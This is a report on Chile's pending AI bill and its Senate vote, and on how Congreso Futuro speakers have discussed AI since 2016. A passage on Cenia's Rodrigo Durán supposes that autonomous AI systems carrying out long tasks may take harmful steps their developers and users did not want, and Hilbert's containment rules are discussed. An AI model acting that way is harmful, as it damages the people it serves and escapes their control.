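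A related dispute, over whether developers may use copyrighted works to train AI without permission, has mostly centred on a different bill. The government put an article on AI and intellectual property into its large economic reform package, the "megarreforma". In July 2026 the finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, promised a third version of the article, while members of the Senate's finance commission doubted that it belonged in the package, according to El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026). Developers need very large amounts of text, images and music, and asking every owner would be slow and expensive. Artists answer that companies are using their work to build products, some of which will compete with them. Artists had already lobbied deputies over the AI bill in 2024, when Christian Torres presented the views of the Unión Nacional de Artistas, a federation of artists'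 unions, guilds and rights societies (Torres 2024, *Proyecto de Ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"*). Rights holders told the deputies that they did not have to choose between technology and copyright.

In *Ley de IA en Chile*, a column published on 3 November, Gandolfi (2026) argued that Chile should stop treating the debate as a contest between people who want to speed AI up and people who want to restrict it. He thought the useful question was which form of governance would protect the public and also let the country develop its own AI. He also warned, in the column's title, of the risk of regulating too late.

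### The vote in November

The commission had practical reasons to wait for the government. Only the president can propose laws on taxes or the powers of public agencies, so the senators could not have written Lincolao's tax break or redesigned the supervisor themselves. Going through 18 articles one by one would also have made little sense if the government was about to replace them all.

The government had promised the amendment within days, but more than two months later it had not arrived. In early November, the commission unanimously approved the existing bill in general. Rojo Edwards, the chair, voted with Daniella Cicardini and Ricardo Celis, from the centre-left, and Luciano Cruz-Coke and Manuel José Ossandón, from the centre-right.

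Senators could vote for the bill because they liked Boric's text or because they agreed with Lincolao and wanted to advance her amendment. The Senate describes the aim as a law "proportional to the context" and to the actual impact of each technology, which fits either view. Supporters of the European approach would say that risk levels are meant to make the law proportional, while its critics would say that fixed levels prevent that.

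Before the vote, the minister could delay with little consequence, because the bill would not advance without her. Once the commission had approved the bill and sent it to the floor, senators would amend Boric's text if no replacement arrived. The commission also set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments and expected the science ministry to present its proposal by then. Edwards, who supports the government, had therefore put pressure on it with the votes of senators who may well oppose the proposal it eventually sends.

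A complete replacement would bring problems. Witnesses in the Chamber commented on a bill with European-style risk levels, so their evidence would be of limited use in judging a text built around investment incentives. The bill would also have to return to the deputies, who must agree to any Senate changes. The Chamber that passed the bill in 2025 has since been replaced, after that November's election, and the new one may not defend the earlier version.

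## What have Congreso Futuro's speakers told Chileans about AI?

Congreso Futuro had panels on AI by January 2016, more than eight years before Chile's government sent Congress an AI bill. AI was one subject among many then, but since 2024 it has been the festival's main theme or close to it. Most of the AI talks that made headlines have been warnings, although the speakers disagree about what to fear.

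### How AI became the main theme

President Michelle Bachelet shared the opening of the 2016 festival with an android. Congreso del Futuro's *Programa 2016* (2016) lists Geminoid H1 right after her, ahead of the presidents of both chambers of Congress. Geminoids are Japanese robots that closely resemble real people. A human operator usually controls them remotely, so this one was more of an attraction than a demonstration of AI. The organisers also put it on a panel, and in a session with the primatologist Isabel Behncke on evolution from ape to human and from human to machine.

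That year, two of about thirty panels had AI in the title, while at least three sessions covered climate change. At one of the AI panels, the neuroscientists Miguel Nicolelis and Rafael Yuste and the physicist Federico Faggin, who helped design the first commercial microprocessor, discussed whether AI was leading to a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person. Yuste made his neurorights proposals a year later.

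The other panel asked whether AI would overtake biological intelligence, and its speakers included the historian Yuval Harari. He also gave an evening talk called "Data Religion", the title of the last chapter of his book *Homo Deus*. In that chapter he describes a growing belief that algorithms with enough data will know people better than they know themselves, which leads people to let algorithms make more of their decisions.

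In January 2024 the organisers made AI the theme of the whole festival, which had 105 speakers, 70 of them from abroad, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Autoridades y expositores compartieron las primicias de Congreso Futuro 2024* (2024). The motto, "¿IAhora qué hacemos?", is a pun on "now what do we do?" that uses IA, the Spanish abbreviation for AI. A three-metre metal version of Rodin's *The Thinker* stood outside the venue and used AI to talk to visitors, La Región Hoy reported. President Boric opened the week by reflecting on AI's risks, according to Cooperativa Ciencia's *Congreso Futuro 2024*.

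Girardi calls the festival an "antenna of the future" that picks up important debates early, according to Puranoticia's *Congreso Futuro 2027 debutará en Estación Mapocho con récord de expositores* (2026). The 2016 panels fit that description, but the 2024 theme fits it less well because ChatGPT had already been in public use for more than a year.

The 2025 motto, "¿Qué humanidad queremos ser?" (What humanity do we want to be?), was broader, and that edition introduced a summit of philosophers. Philosophers have given a large share of the AI talks since. In the 2026 programme, two of roughly forty blocks have AI in the title, and AI comes up in at least five others, on subjects from education to work. The three speakers in one of the two, "Influenciado por IA", were José María Lassalle, a Spanish philosopher and former government official; Andrea Colamedici, an Italian philosopher and publisher;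 and Shigeru Taguchi, who has a doctorate in philosophy and directs a Japanese centre on human nature, AI and neuroscience. The organisers had also scheduled all three for the previous evening's philosophy summit.

The next edition, "El desafío de ser humanos" (The challenge of being human), will run from 11 to 16 January 2027 at the Estación Mapocho cultural centre in Santiago and in the regional capitals, according to Cooperativa's *Congreso Futuro 2027 tendrá más de 130 expositores* (2026). The organisers expect a record of more than 130 speakers, and have announced three summits:

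- The third philosophy summit will include Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, and the Italian philosopher Maura Gancitano.
- A new summit on geopolitics and democracy will include Josep Borrell, the European Union's former foreign policy chief, and Su Xiaohui from China.
- The second summit on the future of work will include Ioana Marinescu, Christina Colclough and Naim Bro, on jobs in a time of automation and AI.

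At the launch, Rojo Edwards, the commission's chair, said the central question was what it means to remain human as AI advances quickly. Paulina Núñez, the Senate's president, named AI regulation and digital violence among the issues Congress would have to address, and promised to turn the scientists' reflections into laws.

### Two opposing views in 2024

The clearest warning about losing control of AI came from Martin Hilbert, a German-born academic at the University of California, Davis, who studies digital information. Shortly before he spoke at the 2024 festival, he described a conversation that he and some colleagues had had over beers in Santiago twenty years earlier. As La Tercera (2024) reported, they had agreed on at least three rules for any future AI:

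1. It should not have a connection to the public internet.
2. It should not learn to program itself.
3. Children, and people without the right knowledge, should not have access to it.

The first two rules would limit the damage if a system went wrong. A system without a connection could not reach other computers, and one that could not rewrite itself would stay roughly as capable as when its developers tested it. AI companies have followed none of the three rules, probably because the rules would have prevented much of what makes AI useful. Their chatbots search the web and have teenage users, and their models help write the software for newer models.

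Hilbert also said that AI "already governs the world", according to El Cronista's *Ya gobiernan el mundo*. This is only loosely true, because algorithms help decide what people read and buy, but people in companies and governments still choose where to use them. He was more accurate when he said that researchers were now trying to find out how a technology carries out tasks when nobody has told it how. Developers train these systems on examples instead of writing out their rules, so even they can't fully explain the results. Press coverage was not very critical, and El Cronista presented him as a Nostradamus of computing.

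Ramón López de Mántaras, a physicist and pioneer of AI research in Spain, took nearly the opposite view at the same edition's session in Antofagasta, in the north. According to Calama en Línea (2024), he began by saying that Isaac Newton could not have explained a mobile phone or told it from magic. He argued that people make a similar mistake with AI when they assume that a technology that looks like magic has no limits.

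In his view, AI is very limited and has nothing to do with human intelligence. Common sense comes from experience of the world and of living with other people, and without it a machine cannot understand language in any depth. It can recognise a tree or write persuasive text without knowing what a tree is.

Two academics from the Universidad Católica del Norte spoke after him, and neither challenged him much. Marcos Domic, who works on cognitive neuroscience, asked whether AI might one day be conscious. He added that people interpret new things through their own experience, so they readily believe that a machine that uses language is like them. Jorge Serrano, a specialist in digital marketing and AI, concluded that AI was only a tool, though a helpful one. He worried about the personal data fed to it, which people give away almost without noticing, for example when they pay at a supermarket.

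AI systems have become far more capable since then, and "very limited" no longer describes their abilities well. López de Mántaras may still be right about whether they understand anything. But a system could damage a power grid without understanding electricity as an engineer does, so understanding matters less to the question of danger than it may seem. López de Mántaras was on the programme again in January 2026.

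Another 2026 speaker, the economist Cuky Pérez, said that people would have to create a user manual for AI, according to Cooperativa Ciencia's *Congreso Futuro 2026*. This idea is more practical than most at the festival, but the way AI works, as Hilbert described it, makes such a manual hard to write. Developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it.

### Screens, work and foreign technology

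Many of the festival's warnings are about phones and social media, where AI chooses, out of sight, what each person sees. In his 2025 speech, Boric questioned constant connection and presented his "new" phone, which had no internet, according to La Nación's *Boric cuestionó la hiperconectividad y presenta su “nuevo” celular sin internet*. He asked the audience to think about how technology affected their daily lives. A simpler phone may well help its owner concentrate, but it offers no protection when a bank or an employer uses AI to assess him. The same edition included a talk on how classroom technology can help pupils learn, according to Cooperativa Ciencia's *Congreso Futuro 2025*.

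A year later the Argentine neuroscientist Mariano Sigman called social media "digital fentanyl". The comparison makes sense for apps that companies design to be hard to put down, but it overstates the harm, because fentanyl, an opioid, can kill with a single dose, while the effects of social media vary a great deal between users. Boric spoke in 2026 too, this time about AI's ethical risks, and José Antonio Kast, then about to become president, promised to "surprise" people with his support for science.

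The philosophers' talks were broader still. Mediabanco reported that in 2025 Lassalle led a panel called "Ethical challenges of artificial civilisation" with Raúl Rodríguez Freire, a literature professor from Valparaíso, who saw a need to "rethink the human". That is hard to disagree with, but it is unclear what a legislator should do about it. Hilbert's three rules may be too strict, but anyone can check whether a company follows them.

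Speakers on work and on foreign technology tended to be more concrete. Milagros Miceli, an Argentine sociologist and computer scientist on the 2026 programme, studies the working conditions of people who produce the data that AI systems learn from, and how they produce it. Her research deals with jobs that AI creates, many of them hidden from its users, which complicates the usual picture of machines replacing workers. That year's work summit included Mark Graham, an Oxford geographer who studies how digital technology changes jobs and global supply chains, and Will Stronge, a leading British campaigner for a four-day week. Economists on the same panel study AI's effects on markets and management.

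Sessions were seldom explicitly about Latin America's dependence on foreign technology, but the subject came up in several forms. A 2016 panel asked whether a monopoly over data was a new kind of power. A 2026 panel asked how companies can exercise authority in a country where they have no physical presence. Its speakers included Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan lawyer and writer who studies how digital technology affects politics. The power of absent companies directly concerns Chile, because its AI bill would apparently not apply to a foreign developer with no Chilean domicile.

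### Rare and missing views

Mental privacy, the subject of the commission's most original work, had a session at a smaller Congreso Futuro event with mostly Spanish speakers, but no block of its own in January 2026. According to SEGIB's *Programa Digital Congreso Futuro* (2025), Sigman gave the session's main talk, on neurorights and AI, and Girardi joined the discussion that followed.

Optimism about AI came mainly from scientists and engineers with a specific use for it. The 2026 speakers included Daniela Mennickent, a Chilean biochemist who uses machine learning to look for signs of gynaecological disease, and Daniel Norero, whose company uses it to breed better crops. In 2025, engineers from the University of Santiago (Usach) showed part of a tour-guide robot that a person with a disability will be able to operate. The Chilean Air Force had asked for it at the previous festival, according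 to Usach's *Meet the representatives of our University at the Congreso Futuro 2025*. Zoltan Istvan, an American writer, was more sweeping than most of the optimists. He promotes transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits. He was on the programme for the first day in 2026, in a block with María José Martabit, who founded a Chilean company that makes software to reduce bias in decisions.

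No block in 2026 was about AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. The programme describes no speaker as an AI safety researcher, someone who works on testing advanced systems and keeping them under human control, though it lists experts on cybersecurity and on protecting children online. Safety researchers may have spoken in other years, and the 2024 event was advertised as including an expert who had "predicted" AI's risks. But the panels on superintelligence in 2016 relied on neuroscientists, a roboticist, a historian and an android, and by 2026 the organisers had put philosophers in charge of much of the subject. Audiences heard plenty about whether AI threatens human values but had less chance to hear how developers test for dangerous behaviour, or how well those tests work.

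### Girardi's argument

Girardi's view of AI is darker than most of his guests'. In *Recuperar la tecnología que nos hizo humanos*, a June column for the public broadcaster TVN, Girardi (2026) argued that technology made humans what they are. He wrote that stone tools let their ancestors eat meat, fire let their brains grow, and printing made the Renaissance possible. These technologies extended human abilities without replacing humans, he argued, and "the hammer was always a hammer." But AI could displace people, he wrote, because it can learn and evolve by itself.

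He warned that institutions designed for human speeds could become obsolete, unable to understand or govern what is happening. He also warned that humans as they are now could come to an end, as he said earlier human species did when later ones replaced them. He accused adherents of the "Dark Enlightenment", an ideology in Silicon Valley, of working against equality and democracy to move to a posthuman world.

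History doesn't support the claim that earlier technology never replaced people. Power looms replaced hand weavers, automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators, and the printing press, one of Girardi's own examples, put copyists out of work. His argument survives this objection if he claims only that people displaced by machines could usually move to work machines could not do, and that a technology that keeps learning might learn that work too. Whether it does depends on how broad AI's abilities become and how cheap it is to use, which the column does not discuss.

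Girardi also moves quickly from losing a job to a machine to the end of the species, which is a very different outcome. The comparison with extinct humans does not justify this step, because nobody designed *Homo sapiens*, whereas companies design AI and governments can regulate those companies. Girardi would probably accept this, since he calls the outcome an ethical decision that people have to make now.

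Rodrigo Durán, the manager of Cenia, Chile's national AI centre, disagrees with him about where the danger lies. In September 2026 he said that AI carried no risk "in itself" and that the threat came from irresponsible use, according to Ferraro (2026), in *Rodrigo Durán, gerente de Cenia*. He did see a real risk in AI in the wrong hands. His view accounts for much of the harm that already worries Chileans, such as fraud or an employer's careless use of a system to choose staff. It accounts less well for the risk from systems that carry out long tasks on their own, because such a system can take a harmful step that neither its developer nor its user wanted, even when both have been reasonably careful.

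If Durán is right, it should be enough to regulate how people use AI, as the AI bill does by classifying uses according to their risk. But if AI's own development could displace people, as Girardi argues, lawmakers would also need rules for the developers of the most powerful models, before anyone uses them.

Girardi concluded that the challenge was to put AI at the service of humanity, not to slow it down, and that the future would depend on how wisely people used it. This is close to Durán's position but hard to reconcile with the rest of Girardi's column. If a technology might end humanity as we know it, there is at least a case for slowing it down, and he gave no reason for rejecting that case. His practical proposal was to rebuild the links between universities, intellectuals and public institutions, which is also what the festival he runs sets out to do.

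### Who listens

The festival's regional sessions bring discussion of AI to people who would not travel to Santiago, and the organisers adapt them to each place. In Antofagasta, a centre of lithium mining, the 2024 session covered lithium in its first half and AI in its second. Rodrigo Alda, a university rector, welcomed the attempt to explain complex subjects in simple words and worried that AI was leaving older people behind. In the Maule, an agricultural region, speakers argued that year for regulating AI, before an audience that Mediabanco's *Expertos plantearon la necesidad de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2024) described as very large. El Maule Informa reported that the 2025 session there covered both sustainable farming and the effects of technology on human life and democracy.

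The seventh Congreso Jóvenes Futuro, the youth edition, took place in August 2026 and was open to people aged 15 to 29. It focused mainly on AI, mental health and work. Corvalán (2026) reports in *Congreso Jóvenes Futuro apuesta por desconectar para volver a pensar* that the aim was to get participants to stop consuming digital content automatically and return to talking face to face. The organisers had therefore already taken a side on a question that young people might have wanted to debate.

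There seems to be no study of what these audiences take away from the talks. Attendance and viewing figures show that many Chileans are interested, but not whether a talk changed anyone's mind about AI or taught them something accurate. People who spend a summer day at a science festival are also unlikely to be typical of the country. The organisers could get a much better idea of the AI talks' effect with a short survey before and after them, asking the same questions of people who did not attend.
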